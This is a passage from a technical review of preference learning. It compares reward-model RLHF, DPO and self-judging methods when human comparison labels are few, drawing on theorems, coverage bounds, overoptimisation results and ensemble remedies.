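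This is consistent with the theorem, in which the two methods choose from the same functions, because two networks can represent the same function even if it is harder to learn with one than with the other. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-probability ratios, one for each token (a word or part of a word). To set the probability of the next token correctly, the model has to take into account how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished answer. Working out the best policy from a scoring rule takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning does that computation using sampled answers, while DPO has to learn the result from the comparisons alone.

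Some direct evidence suggests that scoring summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when scoring is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first shortened the summaries to two words, so that writing one required hardly any planning. Training on new pairs after DPO then raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a person's reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To score a summary this way, a reward model would need the information in the reference summary, and a model with that information could write the reference summary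 itself. In this test the new pairs gave no improvement. The model had not reached its limit, because a second pass of ordinary DPO improved it slightly.

These tests are the best evidence for the hypothesis because it predicted where the method would fail, but neither is conclusive. Sampling 25 two-word summaries of the same post probably produces many duplicates, which would leave little contrast between the best and the worst. An inaccurate reward model would also explain the ROUGE-L result, regardless of how difficult the writing is.

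The most direct evidence on scarce labels comes from Swamy and colleagues, who trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. The reward-model method's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate, so both methods lost about the same number of points. But if win rate grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a constant lead is equivalent to a constant multiple of the labels. For instance, if each tenfold increase in comparisons added 10 points, an 11-point lead would be equivalent to having nearly 13 times as many comparisons.

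The hypothesis also implies that the lead should disappear once there are enough comparisons to teach the language model everything directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this with the full dataset, and infer that summarisation needs far more data than they had. That may be so, but it makes this part of the hypothesis hard to test.

### How much a sparse reward can save

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a case in which a reward model provably needs fewer comparisons. A language model writes two tokens, a and then b. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each choice, and the gold reward is a weighted sum of them:

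$$r^\star(a,b) = \beta\, w^\top \psi(a) + \beta\, e_1^\top \psi(a,b)$$

Here ψ stands for the features and w for the weights on the first token. The reward is sparse, meaning only k of the d weights in w are non-zero. The second term uses a single feature, picked out by e₁, whose weight is given in advance, so the learner only has to estimate w. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A reward model has to find only the k weights that matter. For DPO, the first token's probability must also reflect how good the possible second tokens are, so it has to learn

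$$\beta\, w^\top\psi(a) + \beta\log\sum_{b}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b)}$$

The added term depends on the reference policy and can involve all d features, even though the reward involves only a small number, k. In the environment that Shi and colleagues construct, the term involves all d features, so DPO has to estimate d weights instead of k.

The error is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward difference over the labelled pairs. For M comparisons, the theorem gives these rates, where O marks an upper bound and Ω a lower bound, both up to constant factors. The upper bounds hold with probability 1 − δ.

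| Learner | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model restricted to k non-zero weights | O((k log d + log(1/δ)) / M) |
| Reward model with a penalty on the total size of its weights | O(√((k log d + k log(1/δ)) / M)) |
| DPO fitted by maximum likelihood | O((d + log(1/δ)) / M) |
| DPO with any estimator, on average | Ω(d / M), once M is about d² or more |

Suppose there are 1,000 features, so d is 1,000. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) that an effective reward model built on frozen features can have between 4.2% and 7.5% of its weights active, which puts k between 42 and 75. Since log 1,000 is about 6.9, k log d is between 290 and 518. Ignoring constants, DPO would therefore need 1.9 to 3.4 times as many comparisons as the restricted reward model to reach the same error. With 4,096 features and the same share of active weights, it would need 1.6 to 2.9 times as many.

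This saving is useful, but its conditions don't fit a developer with few labels. The lower bound for DPO applies only when M is around d², which is a million comparisons in this example. The restricted reward model requires a search over every set of k features, which is infeasible at this size. The version with a penalty is practical to compute, but its guarantee is much weaker. At a million comparisons and k = 42, its error bound is about 0.017, while DPO's is 0.001. A standard reward model uses neither the restriction nor the penalty, so training would have to favour the sparse solution on its own.

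A companion theorem extends the result to the trained policies. With the restricted reward model, RLHF falls short of the ideal policy by at most about √(kd log d / M), while DPO falls short by at least about d²/M once M reaches about d². For 1,000 features and 42 active ones, these bounds guarantee that RLHF does better only with between about one million and 3.4 million comparisons. The theorem shows that the structure of a reward can favour a separate reward model, but it doesn't establish whether a developer with 3,000 comparisons should train one.

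Shi and colleagues tested that range more directly. They trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a public safety dataset. Some labels recorded which answer was better overall, and others recorded which was safer. With both kinds of label, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This supports the claim that scoring takes fewer labels to learn, although they compared only the learned rewards, not the resulting policies.

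### When the reward model is the weak link

Shi and colleagues also compare RLHF and DPO when labels are unlimited but one of the models is too limited to represent its target. When the reward model can represent the gold reward but the language model can't represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.

One example has three possible answers, two equally good and one bad. The language model can make one good answer more likely only by making the other less likely. DPO fits the tie between the good answers, which leaves each of the three answers with a one-in-three chance. RLHF uses a score for each answer, so it can make one good answer less likely to favour the other. Within the example's limits on the model, this cuts the chance of the bad answer to about 12%.

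The advantage reverses when the language model can represent the ideal policy but the reward model can't represent the gold reward. DPO then finds the best policy, while RLHF optimises the wrong target. If both models are too limited, the two methods tie when the models can represent the same reward functions, and otherwise either method can win. Small experiments with GPT-2 Large agreed with the predictions for cases where only one model is too limited. RLHF did better than an online form of DPO with half of the language model's layers frozen, and worse with most of the reward model's layers frozen.

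A shortage of labels can also produce a poor reward model, even if a network of that size could represent the true reward function. It harms DPO too, since DPO learns from the same labels. Whether a separate reward model helps depends on whether the shortage harms the reward model or DPO more, and finding out requires experiments.

### Using the same labels both ways

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF and DPO on datasets that differed in answer quality. The experiments used a language model with 160 million parameters, a reward model with 70 million, and a larger reward model as the gold judge. In the high-quality dataset, the preferred answer was the best of 16 samples. Half the pairs in the mixed dataset came from the high-quality dataset, and the other half came from an ordinary procedure in which the model wrote two answers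 and the judge chose one.

Over five runs, DPO did worse on the mixed dataset than on the high-quality one, while RLHF did about equally well on both. Morimura and colleagues attribute this to DPO raising the probability of the preferred answer even when both answers are poor. A reward model can learn from such a pair without teaching the language model to write either answer. The experiment shows that RLHF is more robust to poor answers, which is a different problem from having few labels. This robustness doesn't necessarily lead to a better model, since RLHF's overall gold reward was only comparable to DPO's.

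They then used a reward model to improve DPO's data. Before each pass through the comparisons, the language model wrote a new answer to every prompt. If the reward model scored the new answer above the preferred answer in the dataset, they dropped the pair. With this filtering, a language model of 1.4 billion parameters did as well after DPO on the mixed data as after DPO on the high-quality data. On helpfulness dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.3% to 62.8%, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model had learned from the same comparisons as DPO, so it can improve DPO's results without additional labels, even when its scores never serve as a training reward.

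Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) report a more relevant comparison in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They built PsyCoPref, a dataset of replies to people describing problems such as anxiety or conflict in a relationship. GPT-4o rated replies from various language models on seven principles, including empathy and support for the client's autonomy, and the ratings yielded about 34,000 training pairs. In an ablation, they used DPO to train Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, either directly on these pairs or on new pairs written by the starting model and selected by a reward model trained on PsyCoPref. All other settings were the same.

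The 3-billion-parameter model consistently did better with the new pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter model only matched the best checkpoints from training on the original pairs. At both sizes, performance rose and then fell during training on the original pairs but stayed steadier with the new ones. This steadiness could help a developer who is short of labels, because finding the best checkpoint also takes judgements.

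The gains were larger when Zhang and colleagues repeated the process, with the updated model writing eight new replies to each prompt in every round. The 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o's replies rose from 72.9% with ordinary DPO to 87.0%, and the smaller model's from 58.5% to 69.4%. When they asked for replies of about the same length as GPT-4o's, the larger model's win rate still rose from 49.3% to 77.0%, so longer replies don't account for the whole gain.

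These results favour reward models, but they were obtained under favourable conditions. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o's preferences. Two psychotherapists agreed with its judgements of the final model 82.5% of the time, which provides some reassurance. The dataset also excluded pairs with similar ratings, and the reward models predicted about 98% of the held-out labels. A reward model trained on only a few hundred pairs with similar ratings would be far less accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so the ablation can't show whether the benefit remains when labels are scarce.

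### Making an unreliable reward model safer

The most obvious objection is that a reward model trained on few labels is unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using such a model to score unlimited answers also gives the language model unlimited chances to exploit the reward model's errors. One response is to train several reward models and give an answer a high score only when they all score it highly.

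Besides the plain mean, Coste and colleagues tested two cautious rules: using the lowest score, or subtracting from the mean a penalty for disagreement, weighted by λ:

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \text{variance}_i\, R_i(x,y)$$

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and give another 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2.1 and 3.0. Ranking by the mean favours the second answer, 1.2 to 1.0, although two of the models may have badly overrated it. Ranking by the lowest score favours the first, 0.9 to 0.2. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, also favours the first, because this penalty for disagreement reduces the second answer's score to 0.55 and barely changes the first's.

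Using an ensemble of reward models needs no additional labels. Every model was trained on all the comparisons, since splitting the data would have made each one less accurate.

With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging the scores did with noisy labels. The percentages probably overstate the benefit to a developer who would have stopped earlier, because they compare scores at the end of optimisation, after the single reward model had passed its peak. But stopping at the right time requires held-out labels, so a method that makes the timing less important is still useful when labels are few.

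Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share. If longer answers won nearly all of the training comparisons, five reward models trained on them will probably all favour length, and their agreement will make their scores look reliable. Members that start from the same pretrained model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs, which few developers could afford. The paper proposes a design that needs much less computation, in which the reward models share one network and each has its own final layer. But members that share a network probably also share more errors that the ensemble can't detect.

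## The case for optimising the model directly on the comparisons

Some argue that a developer with few labels is better off without a reward model than using an ensemble to make an unreliable one safer. A reward model summarises the comparisons, so it can lose information but can't add any, and reinforcement learning then finds answers that exploit its errors. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, which avoids the errors of fitting a separate reward model. It also takes less compute, because it doesn't train a reward model or sample answers during training.

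A reward model can also be too small. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, whose developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model. If the reward model is too limited but the language model is not, DPO has the theoretical advantage described earlier.

### The 2023 comparison with reinforcement learning

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they compared it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. In one test, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. That version had no learned reward model, so its shortfall must have come from the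 reinforcement learning. The result supports the claim that the second stage is hard to get right, but it isn't evidence that reward models lose information.

GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's at its best sampling temperature. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also led on news articles, which were not part of either model's preference training, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO.

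Rafailov and colleagues got these results with almost no tuning of β. Needing little tuning could be DPO's most useful property for a developer with few labels, since choosing settings also takes preference judgements. But they didn't vary the number of comparisons, and the PPO baselines may have been weak. For dialogue, they used a publicly available PPO model and couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it outperform a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with no fine-tuning. In later summarisation experiments, Swamy and colleagues got better results with a separate reward model.

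### Why the two objectives can share an optimum

DPO relies on the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective given earlier, in which exp(r/β) reweights the reference policy. Call that policy π*. To see why it is the best one, substitute the expression for the reward in terms of π* and Z(x) into the objective. For any policy π, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

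The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. With β = 0.1, for example, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the better answer by e³, or about 20.

DPO uses this relationship in reverse, treating any policy as the optimum for some reward and fitting that reward to the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this approach can represent every reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Among rewards that differ only by such a term, exactly one has Z(x) = 1 for every prompt, and it equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

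For RLHF and DPO to reach the same policy, several conditions have to hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The reference policy gives every possible answer some probability.
- The reward model can represent the gold reward, and the language model can represent π*.
- Training finds the true optimum at each stage.
- The comparisons determine the reward of every answer, up to a constant for each prompt.

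*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines what happens when the language model can't represent π*. DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the model can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Even with unlimited clean comparisons, DPO can reverse a preference or leave the policy worse than the reference policy. Direct training therefore has its own misspecification problem. With a small dataset, the outcome may also be less predictable, because how often each kind of pair appears is partly luck.

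A shortage of labels breaks the last condition most directly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that the usual claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible answer. But supervised learning can ensure only a small average error on answers like those in the data.

### What few comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose that there are three possible answers to a prompt, and the dataset contains one comparison between two of them. The reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.4 and the unseen answer 0.2. Here are two policies that training might produce:

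| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.76 | 0.038 | 0.202 | 0.55 | 0.40 nats |
| Second policy | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 0.55 | 1.49 nats |

Both policies make the preferred answer 20 times as likely as the rejected one, and the DPO loss depends only on that ratio. The first policy does what the developer wanted. The second almost never gives the preferred answer and nearly always gives an answer that no judge has seen. The second policy's implicit reward is 0.16 for the unseen answer and −0.30 for the preferred one, although no label compares the two.

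One comparison gives a separate reward model no information about the third answer's score either. In RLHF, however, the model samples its own answers during training, and a KL penalty on those answers discourages it from drifting to the unseen third answer. DPO computes its loss only on the two labelled answers, so it does not directly penalise that drift.

The policy that training reaches depends on how the model generalises. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, gradient descent would change only the scores of the labelled pair. By the time the ratio reached 20, the probabilities would be about 0.86 for the preferred answer, 0.04 for the rejected one and 0.10 for the unseen one, which would have become less likely. Language models use the same weights for all their answers, so training on one pair changes the scores of other answers too.

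In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small network that chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it to imitate the preferred sequence and then applied DPO to a single comparison. DPO moved substantial probability to some sequences outside the data and made the two labelled sequences less likely. Two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, had the same effect.

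They also show mathematically why this ambiguity is so common. The loss constrains only differences between labelled answers, and there are far more possible answers than comparisons. For example, if two judges disagree about a pair and the dataset contains both labels, the DPO loss is lowest for every policy that makes the two answers equally likely, including policies that almost never give either answer.

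### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues turn this difference into a theorem about coverage. They assume that the labelled answers come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that for some constant C_glo,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

for every policy π, every prompt and every answer. Partial coverage asks for the same kind of bound, with a constant C_K, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

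Let J(π) be a policy's average gold reward minus β times its KL divergence, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference policy. The theorems say that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{K}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

where K = 2R/β and R is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. In words, DPO comes close to the best policy if the reference policy covers everything that any policy might say. RLHF needs it to cover only policies that stay fairly close to it. Because C_K is never larger than C_glo, the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good at the same ε.

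The constants affect how many labels a developer needs. If ε falls in proportion to 1/M, the shortfall is proportional to C/√M, so doubling C quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee. For real language models, C_glo is enormous. It has to cover a policy that always gives the reference policy's least likely answer, so it is at least one divided by that answer's probability. If that answer has 50 tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance, C_glo is at least 10⁵⁰.

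Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. For example, a reference policy might split its probability evenly between two answers and never give a third. If the first two have a gold reward of zero and β = 0.1, the best policy is the reference policy itself. But if DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both answers, each probability shrinks by a factor of e⁻⁰·¹, from 0.5 to about 0.45, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The learned reward is almost exactly right on all the data, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so J is minus infinity.

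Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so the loss wouldn't be infinite in practice. The guarantee for RLHF is also weaker than it looks, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make a rare answer vastly more likely, so C_K can be very large too. The theorem identifies a weakness of offline training but doesn't show how large its effect is.

Moving probability to unseen answers can sometimes help. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, Song and colleagues described each answer by 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among half of the answers, with the best answer in the other half. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model made the best answer more likely, while the preferred answers in the data became less likely. When the features were removed, a label on one answer gave no information about any other. DPO still moved probability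 to unseen answers, but it could not favour the good ones. The first simulation had over 600 comparisons per feature, so a developer with few labels is probably somewhere between these two cases.

### Controlling divergence with unlabelled answers

If DPO's weakness is that it measures divergence only on labelled answers, sampling more answers should help, even without labelling them. This is the idea behind hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose. At each step, the developer computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons. The current model then writes new answers to prompts from the dataset, and these provide an estimate of its KL divergence from the reference policy. Training minimises

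$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the three-answer example, this penalty separates the two policies that DPO can't tell apart.

HyPO's first results came from small models. On forum-post summaries, it raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% and reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. These are averages over three runs. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO when training continued for five passes over the data.

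The researchers then trained the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with another model's and corrects for length, the HyPO model won 30.7% of the time and the DPO model 28.4%.

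These experiments used full-sized datasets, so they don't show how much HyPO helps when labels are scarce. HyPO samples during training, which requires some of the computation that DPO avoids, and it still did worse than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models might generalise better, in which case controlling divergence would fix only part of the problem.

Researchers have since looked for a weaker requirement than partial coverage. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the good policy the developer hopes to match, so the data needn't cover bad policies. Their method needs no sampling during training, but the proof treats every answer as separate, and its bound grows with the square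 of the number of possible answers. For language, the bound is therefore far too loose to use for setting a label budget.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Removing the reward model doesn't remove overoptimisation. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on human comparisons of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues had earlier fitted the formula d(α − β log d) to reinforcement learning, where d measures distance from the reference policy and α and β are fitted coefficients, with this β separate from the training parameter. The formula also described the new curves well, although a quadratic in d was about as accurate.

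The decline often began early. When β allowed a lot of divergence, most models performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't be the cause. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the model with 6.9 billion was more stable.

A more serious problem for a developer with few labels is that neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward, the usual warning signs, was a useful guide to the win rate among models of the same size. Barla and colleagues similarly found that stopping DPO at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not select the best available model. Held-out comparisons are therefore not enough to decide when to stop training. Someone has to judge the answers that the model writes, and those judgements also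 use up part of the label budget.

Part of the trouble is that each pair has only one label. Suppose 70% of judges would prefer answer A to answer B. With many labels on that pair, the DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. With a single label for A, the recorded preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. A larger β slows this down but doesn't stop it.

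IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the DPO loss with the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, so exceeding the target does not lower the loss. In the 2024 experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. But its loss still depends only on the labelled pair, so it would be the same for both policies in the three-answer example. Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage too.

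### Repeated passes over a small dataset

Developers usually limit DPO's drift towards unseen answers by making only a few passes over the data, according to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024). In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, seven of the eight models were trained with one pass of DPO and the eighth with two.

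The habit of making very few passes through the data is hard to transfer to small datasets. With batches of 32, one pass through 60,000 comparisons gives nearly 1,900 weight updates, but one pass through 500 gives only 16. The developer may need several passes to change the model much, and each one further widens the log-probability gaps between the same few pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

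Barla and colleagues provide newer evidence on repeated passes over the data, though their dataset, UltraFeedback, is large. They trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every case, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tests DPO on much smaller datasets, using a sonnet-writing task scored by chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with a reference text. With 97 comparisons built from the sonnets the model had already learned to imitate, DPO raised the score by 0.19 points, and the score peaked on the second pass through the data. With 65 comparisons on new prompts, DPO raised it by 0.28 points, and it peaked on the fourth pass. With 325 comparisons on only 65 prompts, DPO never improved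 on the starting model.

The last result fits the earlier evidence that extra pairs are a poor substitute for new prompts. The second dataset also left less data for supervised training, because its 65 prompts came from sonnets held back from that stage. The model trained to imitate all the sonnets scored 41.75 before any DPO (its final score minus DPO's gain), while the model that imitated only half of them reached 41.74 after DPO. At this size, the held-back sonnets were as useful for imitation as for comparisons. The differences are small enough to be chance, and overlap with a reference text is a crude measure of a poem, so the study is better evidence that DPO had little effect than that any one arrangement is best.

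### Remedies that need no new labels

One remedy adds a supervised term, which rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely in absolute terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Here α sets the weight of the new term. In the three-answer example, the term adds 0.27α to the loss of the first policy and 3.91α to that of the second, so training now favours the first. ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one stage, includes a similar term. Alfano and colleagues propose a version that begins with imitation and gradually shifts weight to the preferences, and report that it outperformed existing methods on a language-model task.

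The supervised term trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so if an expert chose the better of two bad answers, the model learns to write a bad one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines how well DPO does, while the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. It also shows that an online form of DPO effectively reduces to imitating the preferred answers.

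Imitation may also add little when the preferred answers are ordinary. In the 2023 summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that training only on the preferred summaries barely improved the starting model, probably because a similar model had written them. In that case, the supervised term is useful mainly for keeping the model near answers that judges have seen.

Another remedy is stronger regularisation. The simplest way is to increase β, but in the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, models held closer to the reference policy relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the loss for length changed the results but did not eliminate overoptimisation. χ²PO instead adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which rises much faster than the KL divergence when an answer becomes many times more likely than under the reference policy.

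*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes two methods that change the reference policy. TR-DPO updates it during training. sDPO splits the comparisons into parts and trains on them one at a time, using the model trained on each part as the reference policy for the next. According to *TPMM-DPO*, such methods can control divergence but don't fully deal with systematic label noise. Each update to the reference policy also lets the model move further from its starting point, which seems risky when there are only a few labels.

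Barla and colleagues tested both the supervised term and χ²PO against their own method, PEPO. PEPO divides the comparisons into equal parts and trains a small add-on to the language model on each part with a cautious form of DPO. When the combined model writes, it favours answers that all the members consider likely, so an answer that only one member favours gets little probability. The table gives each method's best win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback:

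| Starting model | DPO with supervised term | χ²PO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

PEPO's lead probably depends on where the answers came from. The theory behind the other two remedies requires knowing how the data were generated, and UltraFeedback's answers came from a mixture of outside models. Barla and colleagues expect the lead to narrow when the reference policy generates the answers, as it might for a developer who is paying for new labels anyway.

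PEPO also has a drawback when labels are scarce, because each member learns from only part of them. Two or three members were enough in these experiments. With more, the 7-billion-parameter models did worse, which Barla and colleagues attribute to each member having less data. UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of prompts, but a developer with 600 comparisons would have only 200 for each of three members. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem in their reward-model ensembles by training every member on all the data.

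The remaining remedy is to distil a reward model into the language model. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model so that the gap between two answers' implicit rewards matches the gap between their scores from the reward model. Each pair then has a finite target, so a single label no longer pushes the gap towards infinity. Adam Fisch and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 and used several reward models to make it more cautious. They found that it reduces overoptimisation. Barla and colleagues cite this finding but did not include the method in their own comparison, so the recent evidence for it is thinner than for the other two remedies.

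Distillation also loses much of the advantage of training directly on the comparisons. The developer still has to fit a reward model to the same few labels, and the language model learns any errors the reward model makes. Distillation does still save compute and tuning, because the language model can learn from the reward model's scores without reinforcement learning.

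## The case for letting the model judge its own answers

A developer can label new answers without a separate reward model by having the language model judge its own answers. Pretraining text includes book reviews, marked essays, bug reports and many examples of people correcting one another, so a model may be able to tell a good answer from a poor one before it has seen any comparisons. If so, a seed set only has to bring out that ability and direct it to the task, which should take fewer labels than teaching it from scratch.

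Like a reward model's scores, self-labels add no new information about what people want. If training on them improves a model, the improvement must come from knowledge the model already had or from practice on its own answers. The difference matters to a developer with few labels, because a small seed set may be enough if the model already has the knowledge, but if the improvement comes mostly from practice, the seed set still has to be large enough to train a decent judge.

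### Judging with no preference labels

In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can judge answers without a seed set. (The initials stand for implicit preference optimisation, which is unrelated to the IPO loss described earlier.) They showed a model a prompt and one answer, asked whether the answer was suitable, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the answer's score. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, eight instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters scored the better answer higher in 60% to 78% of pairs, averaged over four categories.

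This is good evidence that the ability exists, but it varies across models and tasks. On ordinary chat, six of the eight models were right only 56% to 64% of the time, and one was right 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was right 98% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter one only 55%, so the scores probably reflect quirks of the pairs and prompts as well as knowledge. The prompt's wording does matter, since a Qwen model's average fell from 78% to 58% when Garg and colleagues gave it prompts meant for other categories. Finding the right prompt for a new task may take some labelled pairs, which should be counted in M.

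A model's ability to judge answers may not come entirely from pretraining. Instruction-tuned models consistently judged better than the base models they came from, and developers often train such models on large numbers of preference labels before release.

### One model as writer and judge

SELF-JUDGE, the method of Lee and colleagues outlined at the start, uses a large seed set, which in the main experiment consisted of 43,835 human-labelled comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters learned both to write and to judge answers from these comparisons. It also learned to write from the preferred answers in roughly 22,000 further comparisons, which brought the total number of outside labels to about 66,000.

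GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. SELF-JUDGE won 45% of the time. DPO on the original comparisons won 35%, and RLHF with a separate reward model won 33%.

Better judging explains little of that lead. On held-out human comparisons, the model was right 68.3% of the time when it had learned both tasks from the same comparisons, 66.5% when it had learned only to judge, and a separate reward model was right 66.1% of the time. Learning to write good answers therefore seems to help a model recognise them, as the pretraining argument would suggest, but only slightly at this size. (With 13 billion parameters, the gain from learning both tasks was about five points.)

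Lee and colleagues compared three sources of pairs for DPO, starting from the same trained model each time. The original human-labelled pairs gave a win rate of 29%. Self-labelled pairs that the starting model wrote in advance gave 32%, and self-labelled pairs that the model wrote during training gave 45%. Both self-labelled runs used the model's own judgements, so most of the improvement came from training on current answers. A separate reward model could also label those answers.

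SELF-JUDGE's lead over DPO was also much smaller on UltraFeedback, where the seed set had about 57,000 comparisons. SELF-JUDGE won 80.8% of the time on AlpacaEval and DPO won 80.3%, although SELF-JUDGE led more clearly on MT-Bench (6.00 to 5.74 out of 10).

The written reasons that UltraFeedback includes with GPT-4's ratings proved useful. Training the judge to assess separate principles, such as honesty, and to explain each choice raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 84.0%. The more accurate judge didn't produce a better model during training, but it helped choose better answers afterwards. For each prompt, the finished model wrote 16 answers and ran a knockout tournament among them, which takes 15 judgements. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 80.0% to 88.4%. With the judge trained without principles or reasons, the win rate rose from 80.8% to 84.5%. A developer whose experts have time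 for only a few hundred comparisons might therefore benefit from asking them to explain each choice in a sentence.

### Other ways to get a self-label

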